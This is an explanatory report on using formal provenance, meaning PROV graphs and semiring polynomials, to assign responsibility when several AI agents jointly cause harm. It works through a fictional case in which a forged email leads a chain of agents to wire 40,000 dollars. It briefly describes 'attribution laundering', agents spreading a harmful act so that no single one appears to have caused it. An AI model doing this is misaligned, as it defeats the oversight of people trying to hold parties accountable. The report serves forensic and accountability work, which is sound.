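# Attributing responsibility for multi-agent AI outcomes with formal provenance

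## The question, its terms and one incident used throughout

Attributing responsibility for a multi-agent AI outcome means working out which person or organisation has to answer for harm that several AI agents caused together. The usual evidence is the record that the software kept while it ran. Since the late 1990s, database researchers have studied a related but much tidier problem, which is how to record exactly which inputs a result came from and how those inputs combined. They call such a record provenance, and they have good mathematics for it. It is much less clear whether a formal record of this kind can show who is at fault when no single agent did the whole thing.

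*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing fleets of machines under AI control, mentions several people who would want to know what was responsible for a failure. They include an operator who has to choose what to repair, an insurer who has to price the damage, a regulator who wants an explanation, and the maker of the suspected component. They need different things from an answer. The operator can act on a good guess, since a wrong one only leads to another round of repairs, but the maker may be facing a lawsuit and will contest every line of the log. Du and Chen argue that today's logs would not withstand that challenge, because developers keep them for debugging and nothing in them establishes who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. Du and Chen are proposing a replacement, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem, but their criticism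 is fair to the extent that a name and a timestamp in a text file are easy to fake or change.

### Three questions inside "who is to blame?"

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a design for collecting evidence about agent systems, split the matter into three questions that they think current practice runs together:

- What happened? (reconstruction)
- What brought the harm about? (causation)
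- Who must answer for it? (accountability)

Du and Chen hold that each question has its own standard of evidence, and that regulators and courts require an answer only to the question of accountability. The second claim seems a little hasty, because a court normally has to settle what happened and what caused it in order to decide who must answer. Du and Chen report their own findings under the four headings of negligence law, which include causation (the others are duty, breach and harm).

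Still, someone can cause a harm without being accountable for it, or be accountable for a failure that did not cause the harm. A courier who unknowingly delivers a parcel bomb is a cause of the explosion but has done nothing wrong. A night guard who sleeps through a shift while burglars break in through a wall that no guard could have seen has failed in a duty, but the failure made no difference to the burglary. Du and Chen point out that a method that only names one culprit cannot express the guard's case.

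The usual definition of accountability comes from outside computing. Bovens's article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adapts this into five elements, all of which it requires for accountability: the actor, the forum, the standards for judging conduct, the process for hearing the explanation, and the implications that follow. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI itself and finds that too much of today's AI fails it, because nobody can question, argue with or punish it.

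An agent can cause an outcome, but the one who answers for it is always a *party*, meaning a person or an organisation. *Accountability* is a party's duty to answer for an outcome, as distinct from having caused it. An agent can give a reason for anything it did, but a language model's stated reasons do not reliably reflect what determined its behaviour. Sardianos and colleagues therefore treat an agent's account of itself as one more thing for the investigator to explain, rather than as testimony. Punishment suits an agent even less, since any fine falls on a company.

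### Agents, contexts and traces

In this report, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. This definition comes from *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A program gives the model some text. The model writes text back, which may include a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format for an action outside the model, such as looking up an invoice, searching a mailbox or sending a payment. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the job is done.

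A model's *context* is the text it receives on a given turn. Anthropic defines it more exactly as the set of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that go into the model when it produces output. The context includes the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and any documents the agent has fetched, so an email from a stranger can end up a few lines below the rules that the agent is supposed to follow.

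Context also gets shorter as it passes from one agent to the next. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens on a task and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. This is good engineering, but it makes investigation harder because the agent that finally acts may never have seen the document that led to the problem.

A *trace* is the stored record of one run: prompts, model outputs, tool calls, results and messages. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, also includes the agent's reads and writes to its memory. A trace may not link these items to each other. For example, it can show that an email arrived at 9:02 and a payment left at 9:14 without showing whether the two were related. *Provenance* supplies these links in a structured account of which inputs and steps an outcome came from.

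Wang and colleagues also distinguish between what influenced an outcome and what supported it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. Investigators need to trace influence to establish causation, but support matters more when judging whether somebody should have stopped the action, given the information in front of them.

### Provenance as databases use the word

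*Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) traces the term "provenance" to the art world, where it means the history of who has owned a work. The provenance of a piece of data is the record of how it was derived from other data. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) described provenance as increasingly important for scientific databases, whose users must know where an entry came from to judge whether it is accurate and up to date.

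Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain why provenance became necessary. People used to trust a database because somebody competent was in charge of it. Then data moved online, where anyone could copy it, alter it and mix it with other data. The answer to a query (a formal request to a database) was only as reliable as the rows it came from, and the user could not see which rows those were. Provenance explains an answer by identifying those rows.

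Their example is a travel portal with two tables, one of agencies and one of tours. A user asks for every agency that offers a boat tour, along with its phone number, and the answer includes an agency called BayTours. Three rows took part in producing that line:

- the row for BayTours in the table of agencies
- a BayTours boat tour to Santa Cruz
- a BayTours boat tour to Monterey

This set is the *lineage* of the answer. It contains all the inputs that took part in deriving the outcome, but doesn't record how they combined. Deleting the Santa Cruz tour leaves BayTours in the answer, because the Monterey tour also supports it, but deleting the agency row removes BayTours. Lineage lists all three rows without distinguishing them. Cheney and colleagues also describe richer kinds of provenance that keep the combinations separate, so that the agency row with Santa Cruz is one sufficient set and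 the agency row with Monterey is another. This distinction matters for assigning blame, because an input can be in the lineage without having made a difference to the outcome.

Even a complete log of actions can make it hard to tell what those actions changed. In an example from Glavic, Bob, a database administrator at a bank, adds 10,000 dollars to each of his two accounts and offsets it by taking about a cent from every account in the bank. The audit log contains both commands in full. But Bob selected his accounts by state, age and balance rather than by his social security number, so a reader of the log cannot easily tell whose accounts changed. A record of which rows each command affected would show this immediately. Glavic concedes that the example is too simple to be realistic, but somebody reading an agent trace is in much the same position, with a record of every action, and can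 only guess at their effects.

People now want provenance for agents too. Wang and colleagues make a modest case for it, arguing that you can't tell from a final answer, even a correct one, which evidence the agent relied on or whether its tool calls were justified, or, when a run fails, where the failure began. Others go further, and *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls provenance a necessary condition for responsible agents. The obvious worry is that a language model, unlike a database query, is not a short formula that anybody can inspect.

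### The incident: a forged email and 40,000 dollars

The following case is fictional. It is small enough to work through by hand, and it contains most of what makes real cases hard.

A company pays its bills through a chain of AI agents. A forged email, which appears to come from a cleaning contractor that the company pays regularly, gives new bank details. An intake agent extracts the details and passes them on. Two reviewing agents check the change and both approve it, although the company's rules require only one approval. A payment agent then sends 40,000 dollars to the new account, which belongs to the fraudster. A fraud monitor should raise an alarm about payments like this one, but it does not.

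| Letter | What it is | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| e | the forged email | gave the new bank details |
| a | the intake agent | extracted the details |
| c | a reviewing agent | approved the change |
| d | a reviewing agent | approved the change |
| p | the payment agent | sent 40,000 dollars to the fraudster |
| m | the fraud monitor | stayed silent |

The company bought intake, payment and review from three different suppliers. One supplier built both reviewers, c and d.

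The fictional case is unusual only in that agents do the work of human accounts-payable staff. Microsoft (2026) reports a campaign of more than a million emails between August 3 and 5, 2026, in which the sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and told their accounts-payable staff to pay an invoice of nearly 50,000 dollars. Below the request were a detailed fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and a fake exchange between the two companies' executives about the purchase. The sender had registered a lookalike ServiceNow domain on July 31. The number of emails doesn't show how many companies paid, but many companies do fall for this kind of fraud, known as business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from it at 3 billion dollars for 2025.

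The fraudster is to blame but has probably disappeared with the money, so the company and its three suppliers are left to argue over the rest of the blame. Each of the three questions is difficult to answer.

The first step is to establish what happened. If each supplier keeps the logs of its own agents, nobody holds the whole trace, and the supplier that holds the best evidence about the reviewers also has the most to lose from it. Sardianos and colleagues build their entire design around this problem, which they describe as the record being "produced by the suspects".

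Causation is harder to establish. The natural test of whether a reviewer caused the payment is whether it would have gone through without that reviewer's approval. It would have in both cases, because c and d both approved it and one approval was enough. By this test, neither reviewer caused the payment, although it needed approval from at least one of them. Sardianos and colleagues worry about agents that deliberately spread a harmful act around to get this result, and they call this attribution laundering. Nobody in the fictional case planned it, and the company presumably thought a second reviewer would make the process safer. The monitor is difficult for a different reason, because it contributed by failing to act and a trace mostly records things that happened.

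Someone has to answer for the outcome. Reviewers c and d each look harmless when considered alone, but they are two copies of a single supplier's work. Should that supplier be able to defend c by pointing to d? The company also has to answer for its rule that one approval was enough.

### The order of the investigation

An investigator who wants to use formal provenance on this case first links the scattered records into a graph, so that a path runs from the email to the payment. The investigator then annotates each outcome in the graph with an algebraic expression for the ways it could have come about. These expressions use structures called semirings, which have one operation for alternatives and another for inputs used jointly. From the expression, the investigator can work out which inputs count as causes, and how strongly. Because these calculations rely on a record that may give a poor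 picture of how the agents really behave, the next step is replay, which means running the agents again from some point in the recorded run, with one thing changed, to see whether the payment still goes through. It makes sense to name a responsible party only after replay.

While it is still setting the system up, the company has to decide how much detail to record and how to protect the record against people who would like to change it or lose part of it. If the log for c holds only the word "approved", nobody can later find out which lines of the email c had in its context. Sardianos and colleagues want deployers to publish in advance what their records will be able to show, so that a tribunal can tell evidence that never existed from evidence that has gone missing. This report explains both decisions after the analyses, because it is hard to say how much detail is enough, or which entries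 most need protecting, before seeing how the calculations use the record.

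## Turning the records of a run into a provenance graph

In the fictional payment fraud, three suppliers and the company hold the logs, perhaps in four different formats. To connect them, an investigator needs one way to record what used what and what produced what. The usual choice is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard defined in *PROV-DM* (2013). PROV is older than language-model agents and includes nothing made for them, but its few categories fit a trace fairly well.

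### What goes into a PROV graph

PROV has three kinds of node:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

In PROV, "agent" covers people and organisations as well as running software, so the payment agent, the supplier that built it and the company that deployed it would all count. This report keeps the earlier meaning of "agent" and uses "actor" for anything that PROV calls an agent. In an agent's run, the entities are mostly data items and the activities are steps.

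These are the edges that matter most:

| Edge | Runs from | To | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| used | a step | a data item | the step began to use the item |
| wasGeneratedBy | a data item | a step | the step finished producing the item |
| wasInformedBy | a step | an earlier step | the later step used something that the earlier one produced |
| wasAssociatedWith | a step | an actor | the actor had a role in the step |
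| wasAttributedTo | a data item | an actor | the actor bears some responsibility for the item |
| actedOnBehalfOf | an actor | another actor | the first did the work as a delegate of the second |

The edges between steps and data items point back in time, from a result to whatever it came from. W3C defines the wasInformedBy edge as an exchange of "some unspecified entity" between two activities, so it is useful when a supplier confirms that its agent sent something to the payment agent but won't disclose what.

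### The forged email as a graph

A trace has to be converted into a provenance graph, because one line of a log often holds a tool call, its arguments and its result together. Wang and colleagues point out that this means splitting such a line into a step (the call) and a data item (the result), with an edge between them. They also don't draw an edge just because one event followed another. Timestamps already record the order, so an edge has to represent more than that.

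In the payment case, ten edges connect the steps and the data:

1. The extraction step used the forged email.
2. The new bank details wasGeneratedBy the extraction step.
3. The review by c used the bank details.
4. The review by d used the bank details.
5. The approval from c wasGeneratedBy the review by c.
6. The approval from d wasGeneratedBy the review by d.
7. The payment step used the bank details.
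8. The payment step used the approval from c.
9. The payment step used the approval from d.
10. The transfer of 40,000 dollars wasGeneratedBy the payment step.

Each step is linked to the agent that carried it out by a wasAssociatedWith edge, and each agent is linked to the company by an actedOnBehalfOf edge. The forged email's "From" line names the cleaning contractor, so software that fills in wasAttributedTo edges from email headers would attribute the forgery to an innocent firm. The actedOnBehalfOf edges record delegation, but they don't establish who is responsible. W3C gives the example of a student acting for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and adds that "we do not say explicitly who bears responsibility and to what degree".

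The transfer's history does not include the fraud monitor, m, because the monitor contributed nothing to the transfer. If the monitor checked the transfer, the graph has a step for the check and an edge from that step to the transfer, but if it never ran, it has no step at all. The company could have avoided this gap by making the payment step read an all-clear from the monitor before sending any money. A mistaken all-clear would then be part of the transfer's history, like any other data item the payment step read.

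Records from suppliers who each saw only part of the run also have to be joined. PROV has a construct for this called a *bundle*, a named set of statements that is itself an entity and can therefore have its own provenance. In W3C's example, Bob saw the first version of a report being created, and Alice saw a second version being created from the first. Each of them writes a bundle, and an aggregator merges the two into a third bundle with edges back to both. In the payment case, each supplier's records would be a bundle attributed to that supplier, so a reader could see that only the reviewers' own supplier vouches for the reviews.

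The merge works because Bob and Alice use the same identifier for the first version of the report. If the intake supplier and the reviewers' supplier label the same bank details differently, the merged graph splits into disconnected pieces that somebody has to match by hand.

W3C also publishes rules for checking whether a PROV record is *valid*, meaning that it describes a consistent history. Some of the rules concern the order of events. For example, a step can't use a data item before it exists. If the record shows the payment step using an approval three minutes before the reviewer produced it, the investigator has good reason to check whether a clock was wrong or someone falsified the record. These checks wouldn't catch a supplier that lied consistently.

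### Giving each state a version

Real agents often work in loops. Suppose reviewer c had sent the bank details back and asked the intake agent to read the email again. The extraction and the review would then depend on each other, and anyone following the edges back from the payment could circle between them without end.

PROV avoids this by requiring entities to have fixed aspects. When somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, W3C treats the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge as two entities, and the drive uses the first and generates the second. Likewise, the bank details before and after c's query are two entities, versions 1 and 2, and an edge marks version 2 as a *revision* of version 1.

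To avoid loops, the graph needs a separate activity for each model call as well as separate versions of the data. If one activity covers everything the intake agent did that day and another covers everything c did, each has used the other's messages, which creates a loop again. A single call reads all of its inputs before it produces its output, so with one activity per call, every edge between activities and data runs from something later to something earlier. Following those edges always leads back in time and so can't return to the starting point.

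An agent's long-term memory needs the same treatment. Wang and colleagues count a new note as replacing an old one if it occupies the same slot in memory, however different the wording. A memory store that keeps old versions can log these replacements directly. Otherwise, someone has to infer which note replaced which, and may never find out what information the agent had when it acted.

### Walking backward and forward

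Once the graph has no loops, the two basic procedures are simple. To trace backward, the investigator starts at the harm, follows the wasGeneratedBy edge to the step that produced it, and follows that step's used edges to everything it read. The investigator repeats this for each data item not yet visited and stops at items that no recorded step produced. In the example, the trace goes from the transfer to the payment step, then to the bank details and the two approvals, then through the reviews and the extraction to the forged email. It stops there because the email came from outside. The data items collected along the way are the lineage of the transfer. The trace crosses each edge at most once, so it takes little computation even on a large graph.

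Tracing forward means following the same edges in the opposite direction from a bad input, which lets the company find what else it has to clean up. From the email, this walk reaches the bank details, the approvals and the transfer, as well as the monitor's check, which the backward walk misses. The results can differ much more on a bigger graph. If the company had saved the new bank details to its list of suppliers, the forward walk would find every later invoice that it paid to the fraudster, while the backward walk would explain only the one known harm.

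### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

Somebody still has to write down all these edges while the agents run. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV for this purpose and supply open-source software that does the recording. Some agent frameworks already keep prompts and responses, but they tend to keep them apart from the rest of the workflow, so it is hard to see what an agent's answer went on to affect. PROV-AGENT puts both in one graph, using these classes:

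| Class | Kind of PROV node | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | agent | the AI agent itself |
| AgentTool | activity | one execution of a tool |
| AIModelInvocation | activity | one call to a model |
| Prompt | entity | the text that went into the call |
| ResponseData | entity | the output that came back |
| AIModel | not specified | the model's name, provider and settings |

The graph links a model invocation to the prompt and model it used and to the response it generated. A wasAttributedTo edge links the response to the agent, and wasInformedBy edges link a tool execution to the model invocations it relied on. The same graph includes ordinary tasks and their data, connected by standard PROV edges, along with records of which machine did the work and how busy it was.

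The capture relies on *decorators*, lines that a Python programmer writes above a function to wrap it in extra code. The PROV-AGENT decorator records the inputs and outputs of each run of a tool and links them to the agent that ran it. A wrapper around the language model stores each prompt and response with the model's details. This takes the programmer little work, but a tool without the decorator leaves no such record. The software stores only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the design allows for more. That is too little for the payment case, because the two names would not show that one supplier built both c and d.

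Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for printing metal parts that was under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts how different control decisions would affect the coming layers, and another program scores the options. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice could spoil everything above it. The graph represents this loop by recording the decision, model call and sensor data separately for each layer.

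The demonstration covers five queries:

1. What is the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input data?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, from which scored options and with what reasoning?
3. Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later activities?
5. Where did erroneous data come from, and how did it spread?

The first three queries are backward walks, the fourth is a forward walk, and the fifth needs both. To find the "reasoning" in the second query, the investigator reads the model's response, which has the same weakness as any agent's account of itself.

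Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and it is best seen as a demonstration that the queries are possible. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they used a workflow that mimics the planned one. They give no figures for how much the recording slowed the workflow, how much storage it took, how many events it missed, or how often the queries returned the right answer. They also report no test of whether someone could find a planted error. The third query, for example, begins with a hallucination that somebody has already spotted.

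### "Influenced" and "supports" are different edges

The used edge claims very little, only that the software supplied an item to a step. Wang and colleagues therefore propose nine kinds of edge for agent runs. Five of them are enough to see the idea:

| Edge | What it claims | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | the step received the item | read the log |
| Depend-on | without the item, the step would have gone differently | run the step again without the item |
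| Trigger | without the item, the step would not have happened | run it again, unless software starts the step automatically |
| Derive | one item's content is a transformation of another's | compare the contents |
| Support | one item's content justifies a claim or an action | ask a third party to read both |

Depend-on and Trigger are the edges that mean "influenced". Support is independent of them, because a document can support a decision even if the agent never opened it. PROV has no edge for support because it describes how things came about and doesn't compare their contents.

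A Support edge can't show that a source is fake, as the forged email illustrates. Wang and colleagues ask whether the source's content, *taken as given*, justifies the claim strongly enough to pass a threshold that the annotators fix in advance. An email announcing new bank details, taken as given, is a decent reason to believe that the details have changed. The forgery could therefore earn a Support edge, unless the annotators had set a stricter threshold, such as a phone call to a number already on file. The edge is still worth having, because someone has to decide what the reviewers should have required.

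The edges also differ in how trustworthy they are. Software can log Use edges directly, but a person or a model has to infer Depend-on edges afterwards, usually with the help of a re-run. The least trustworthy edges are the ones the agent declares itself, such as a citation in its answer. Wang and colleagues classify claims about which agent is responsible as inferred. A log can record that an agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

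Nobody yet has a good way to measure whether a graph is right. Wang and colleagues catalogue 25 benchmark entries and find none that tests the whole chain from evidence to action to recovery. Among the systems they survey, few combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as debugging and auditing, and there is little reporting of protection against tampering. They selected the literature by hand and had no independent second coder, so "none" means none in what they read.­

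More fundamentally, one run can have several defensible graphs. Annotators disagree about whether an unnecessary document in the context counts as a dependency, and about whether a step came from a new observation or an earlier plan. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could draw a different graph in good faith. Wang and colleagues consider one remedy, which is to keep only the edges needed to explain the outcome, but they warn that this discards cases in which several inputs were each enough to produce it. The payment is such a case. A minimal graph would include one reviewer and omit the other, with no principled way to choose between them.

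### Accurate records of wrong judgments

Some systems record a workflow's dependencies explicitly as it runs instead of inferring them. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tests one called MATRIX, a layer of ordinary software around a language model. It permanently records policies, facts, decisions, tasks and the evidence that each task is complete. Edges link each later item to the version of the policy or fact it relied on.

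In one test, the agents bring a new vendor on board in six tasks. Before the case closes, a new privacy policy changes the evidence that one task requires. MATRIX traces forward from the old policy and repeats only that task. The comparison workflow has no dependency edges, so it repeats all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeats 3 tasks and the comparison workflow repeats 18. Both final results comply with the new policy.

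This is a neat demonstration of forward tracing, but the three runs repeat a single scenario that Salas wrote, and the system is told about the policy change rather than having to notice it. The saving also depends on the declared edges being complete. If one had been missing, MATRIX would have left an outdated task in place, whereas repeating everything would have caught it.

MATRIX can also withhold a decision when a required kind of document is missing. On Salas's own test cases, this completeness rule never blocked a complete packet of documents in 120 runs. Salas then had separate model sessions assemble 30 new packets and others judge them without seeing the rule. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete packets, but also all 7 complete ones, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored the same. After an attempted repair, it let through only 3 of the 20 complete packets in a larger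 set. The judges were models rather than people, and they agreed with each other on only 26 of the first 30 packets, but this is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

The software had followed its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. Salas acknowledges that the record itself has the same weakness, because if a model accepts the wrong policy as applicable, MATRIX will preserve the mistake. In a separate test of policy decisions, one version of the system accepted an irrelevant exception in 2 of 15 runs, even though it chose the expected action every time. In the payment case, every edge in the record could be accurate even if the record contained a forged email accepted as fact, two approvals that cite the email, and a payment that cites the approvals.

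### What a path can show

Even an accurate path from the email to the transfer shows only that the email *could* have influenced the transfer. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but nobody would normally say the painting derives from that paint. A chain of used and wasGeneratedBy edges is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish whether an output actually derives from an input.

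This gap is wide with language models because a model receives its whole context on every call. If reviewer c had ten documents in its context, the graph has ten identical edges, even though the approval may have depended on only one document. Paths are more useful for ruling things out. A document with no path to the transfer did not feed into it, provided the record is complete. If the record is incomplete, a missing path may only mean that nobody recorded it.

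Three paths lead from the transfer back to the forged email: one directly through the bank details, one through c's approval and one through d's. The two reviewers look equally involved, and the ten edges don't show that one approval would have been enough. The graph would be the same if the company had required both approvals, in which case either reviewer alone could have stopped the payment.

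## Annotating the graph with semirings

To show whether the payment needed one approval or both, an investigator has to mark whether each step needed all of its inputs or could proceed with any one of them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) worked out an algebra for this in *Provenance Semirings*.

Green and colleagues had noticed that database researchers were doing almost the same calculation for four purposes: counting duplicate rows, working with tables where rows might be missing, attaching probabilities to rows, and tracing lineage. In every case, each row carried an annotation, and a query combined the annotations as it combined the rows. Green and colleagues wanted a general version for ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between peers, where they needed to decide which data to trust and what else to remove when somebody deleted a row. An investigator has much the same questions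 about the payment.

### What a semiring is

Grädel and Tannen (2019), in *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games*, give a compact definition. A *commutative semiring* is a set of values with two operations, + and ·, and two different special values, 0 and 1. For all values x, y and z:

- x + y = y + x, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), and x + 0 = x
- x · y = y · x, (x · y) · z = x · (y · z), and x · 1 = x
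- x · (y + z) = x · y + x · z
- 0 · x = 0

The whole numbers from 0 upwards obey these laws with ordinary addition and multiplication. True and false also obey them if + means "or" and · means "and". The symbols can stand for any operations that obey the laws, which don't require subtraction or division.

In provenance, · combines items that a derivation used jointly, and + combines alternative derivations. An item annotated 0 is absent, and an item annotated 1 is present but not worth tracking. The operations have to be assigned this way because of how 0 behaves. If one of two jointly needed items is missing, the result is missing too, which matches 0 · x = 0. If one of two alternatives is missing, the other still works, which matches 0 + x = x. Counting supports the same assignment. If there are 2 ways to get an invoice and 3 ways to get an approval, there are 2 · 3 = 6 ways to get both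 and 2 + 3 = 5 ways to get one or the other.

There is also a more formal reason to use semirings. Database software speeds up a query by rewriting it as an equivalent one that runs faster. Green and colleagues prove that a list of standard equivalences holds for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. The list omits the rule that merging a table with itself changes nothing, because that rule fails when copies are counted.

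### The rules, on a table of approvals

Suppose the company keeps its approvals in a table and annotates each row with one letter. Change 17 is the forged bank details, and change 18 is unrelated.

| Change | Reviewer | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | c | c |
| 17 | d | d |
| 18 | c | f |

A second table holds the changes that the intake agent extracted. Its row for change 17 has the annotation a · e, because the intake agent and the email produced it jointly. To find out whether change 17 has at least one approval, the company's software can use these operations:

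- *Selection* keeps the rows that meet a condition. It multiplies a row's annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if not. Selecting change 17 leaves c and d as they are and turns f into 0.
- *Join* matches rows from two tables and multiplies their annotations. Joining the approvals to the extracted changes gives one row with a · e · c and another with a · e · d.
- *Projection* drops columns. Rows that become identical merge, and their annotations add up. Without the reviewer column, change 17 has a single row with a · e · c + a · e · d.
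- *Union* combines two tables with the same columns and adds the annotations of any row that appears in both. If each reviewer kept a separate list of approved changes, the union of the lists would give change 17 the annotation c + d.

A programmer could take the union of the two lists first and then join it to the extracted changes, which gives a · e · (c + d). By the distributive law, this equals the result of the projection. The two should be equal, because the provenance of a payment shouldn't depend on how somebody wrote the query.

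The payment agent then acts on the approved change, which multiplies everything by p:

p · a · e · (c + d) = paec + paed

This is the *provenance polynomial* of the transfer. Each term is one complete way to derive the transfer. If the company had required both approvals, the polynomial would be the single term paecd, so the polynomial distinguishes two cases that looked the same in the graph.

With a database query, anyone can read the plus sign off the text of the query. In the payment case, it comes from the company's rule that one approval is enough. The investigator has to find that rule in the code of the payment step or in a policy document, because the logs alone would fit either polynomial. The monitor, m, does not appear in the polynomial, and failures to act need separate treatment.

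### One polynomial, many questions

A *valuation* replaces each letter with a value from a semiring, and the investigator then computes the result with that semiring's + and ·. The values below are made up for the fictional case.

| Question | Values | + is | · is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | every letter is 1 | addition | multiplication | 2 |
| Is the transfer derivable without c? | c is 0, the rest 1 | or | and | yes |
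| Is it derivable without c and d? | c and d are 0, the rest 1 | or | and | no |
| How far can anyone trust its best derivation? | e = 0.2, a = 0.9, p = 1, c = 0.95, d = 0.9 | maximum | multiplication | 0.171 |
| How good is the weakest item in its best derivation? | the same scores | maximum | minimum | 0.2 |
| Does any derivation use only trusted items? | e is untrusted, the rest trusted | or | and | no, so the transfer is untrusted |
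| How many hours would it take to check one whole derivation? | e = 1, a = 3, p = 2, c = 5, d = 4 | minimum | addition | 10 |
| What clearance does a reader need to see one whole derivation? | c is secret, d is confidential, the rest are open | lowest | highest | confidential |

For the trust scores, the derivation through c comes to 1 · 0.9 · 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.171 and the one through d to 1 · 0.9 · 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.162, so the maximum is 0.171. Grädel and Tannen treat values in this semiring as confidence scores. The forged email's 0.2 lowers both results, so a score like this could have been a useful warning before the payment. But someone has to assign the 0.2, which is much easier to do after the company has lost 40,000 dollars.

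The clearance question matters in lawsuits because suppliers will want to keep some of their logs secret. *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) illustrates it with the staff list of an intelligence agency. A query checks whether any city has two employees. A reader with "restricted" clearance can learn that the answer is yes, because that clearance is enough for the director and the janitor in New York. Every pair of employees in Paris or Berlin requires a higher clearance.

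Setting c to 0 also assumes that everything else stays the same. If d had been built to check changes more carefully when nobody else had approved them, removing c might have stopped the payment after all. The calculation would miss this because it covers only the derivations that the investigator wrote down.

### Calculate once, evaluate later

A theorem justifies computing all the answers in the table from one polynomial. Let X be the set of letters and N[X] the set of polynomials in those letters with whole-number coefficients, which is itself a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues show that for any commutative semiring K, and any choice of a value in K for each letter, there is exactly one way to extend that choice to all of N[X] while preserving 0, 1, + and ·. This extension substitutes the chosen values for the letters and calculates the result.

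An investigator can therefore get an annotated answer in two ways. One is to put the values into the tables at the start and run the query with K's operations. The other is to put letters into the tables, run the query once to get polynomials, and substitute the values afterwards. Both give the same result for every query built from the four operations above. In one of their examples, an answer has the polynomial 2r² + rs. With 5 copies of row r and 1 copy of row s, substitution gives 2 · 25 + 5 · 1 = 55, the same as counting the copies directly.

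This property, called *universality*, suits an investigation because the questions keep changing. At first the operator may only want to know whether reviewer c was necessary. Later the bank may confirm that the email was a forgery, the insurer may want a trust score, and a court may exclude one supplier's logs as evidence. Each of these changes some values but not the polynomial, so investigators don't have to rerun the original queries, which helps if the underlying tables have since changed.

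Senellart's software, ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database system, takes this approach. It gives each row a unique identifier and rewrites each query so that every answer comes with an expression made of those identifiers. To evaluate the expression, a user supplies a table of values and defines the two operations.

Universality covers only questions that some commutative semiring can express. For example, the polynomial doesn't record order, because x · y = y · x, so it can't show whether c approved before d. The investigator has to keep the graph and its timestamps to determine that.

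### What simpler records throw away

Many systems store less than the full polynomial to save space. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations* (Green, 2011) orders the common kinds of provenance by how much information they keep. The table below shows what each kind keeps for the answer with the polynomial 2r² + rs. Two of that answer's three derivations use row r twice, and the third uses r together with s.

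| Kind of provenance | Annotation | What it loses compared with the full polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, N[X] | 2r² + rs | nothing |
| Boolean polynomials, B[X] | r² + rs | how many derivations used the same items |
| Trio(X), named after a database project | 2r + rs | how many times a derivation used each item |
| Why-provenance, Why(X) | {{r}, {r, s}} | both of these |
| Positive Boolean formulas, PosBool(X) | r | both, and any derivation that contains a smaller one |
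| Lineage, Lin(X) | {r, s} | both, and which items went together |

Anyone with the full polynomial can work out all the others, and why-provenance is enough to work out the last two. The losses can't be undone. Positive Boolean formulas and lineage discard different things, so neither can replace the other. (The terms have shifted a little over the years. The 2007 paper uses "why-provenance" for what Green later calls lineage.)

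Lineage takes the least storage and is the least useful for assigning blame, for the same reason as in the BayTours example. The payment's lineage is {p, a, e, c, d} whether the company required one approval or both. Its why-provenance is {{p, a, e, c}, {p, a, e, d}} if the company required one and {{p, a, e, c, d}} if it required both.

Positive Boolean formulas keep what is needed to work out the effect of a deletion, but they can lose participants. In the table, s no longer appears because r was enough without it. Similarly, if a manager had countersigned c's approval in a derivation where c's approval alone was enough, the formula would not include the manager. This doesn't affect whether the payment goes through, but an investigator using the formula to list people to interview would miss someone who was involved.

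Exponents are the safest thing to discard for most questions, but they affect the trust score. In the graph, the payment step read the bank details directly and also read an approval from a reviewer who had read them, so each derivation used the email and the extraction twice. In the table of approvals, c and d stood for the logged approvals, which were not traced back any further. If the investigator traces them back, the polynomial becomes p · a² · e² · (c + d), and with the same scores the result falls from 0.171 to about 0.031.

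The right figure depends on what the scores mean. If 0.9 for the intake agent reflects the risk of a misreading each time it runs, one run should count once, however many agents use its output. Similarly, an email is no more likely to be forged because two agents read it. The lower figure would make sense if each use brought a new risk. The investigator has to decide this before dropping the exponents. The figure of 0.171 counts each item once per derivation.

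### Why probabilities don't fit

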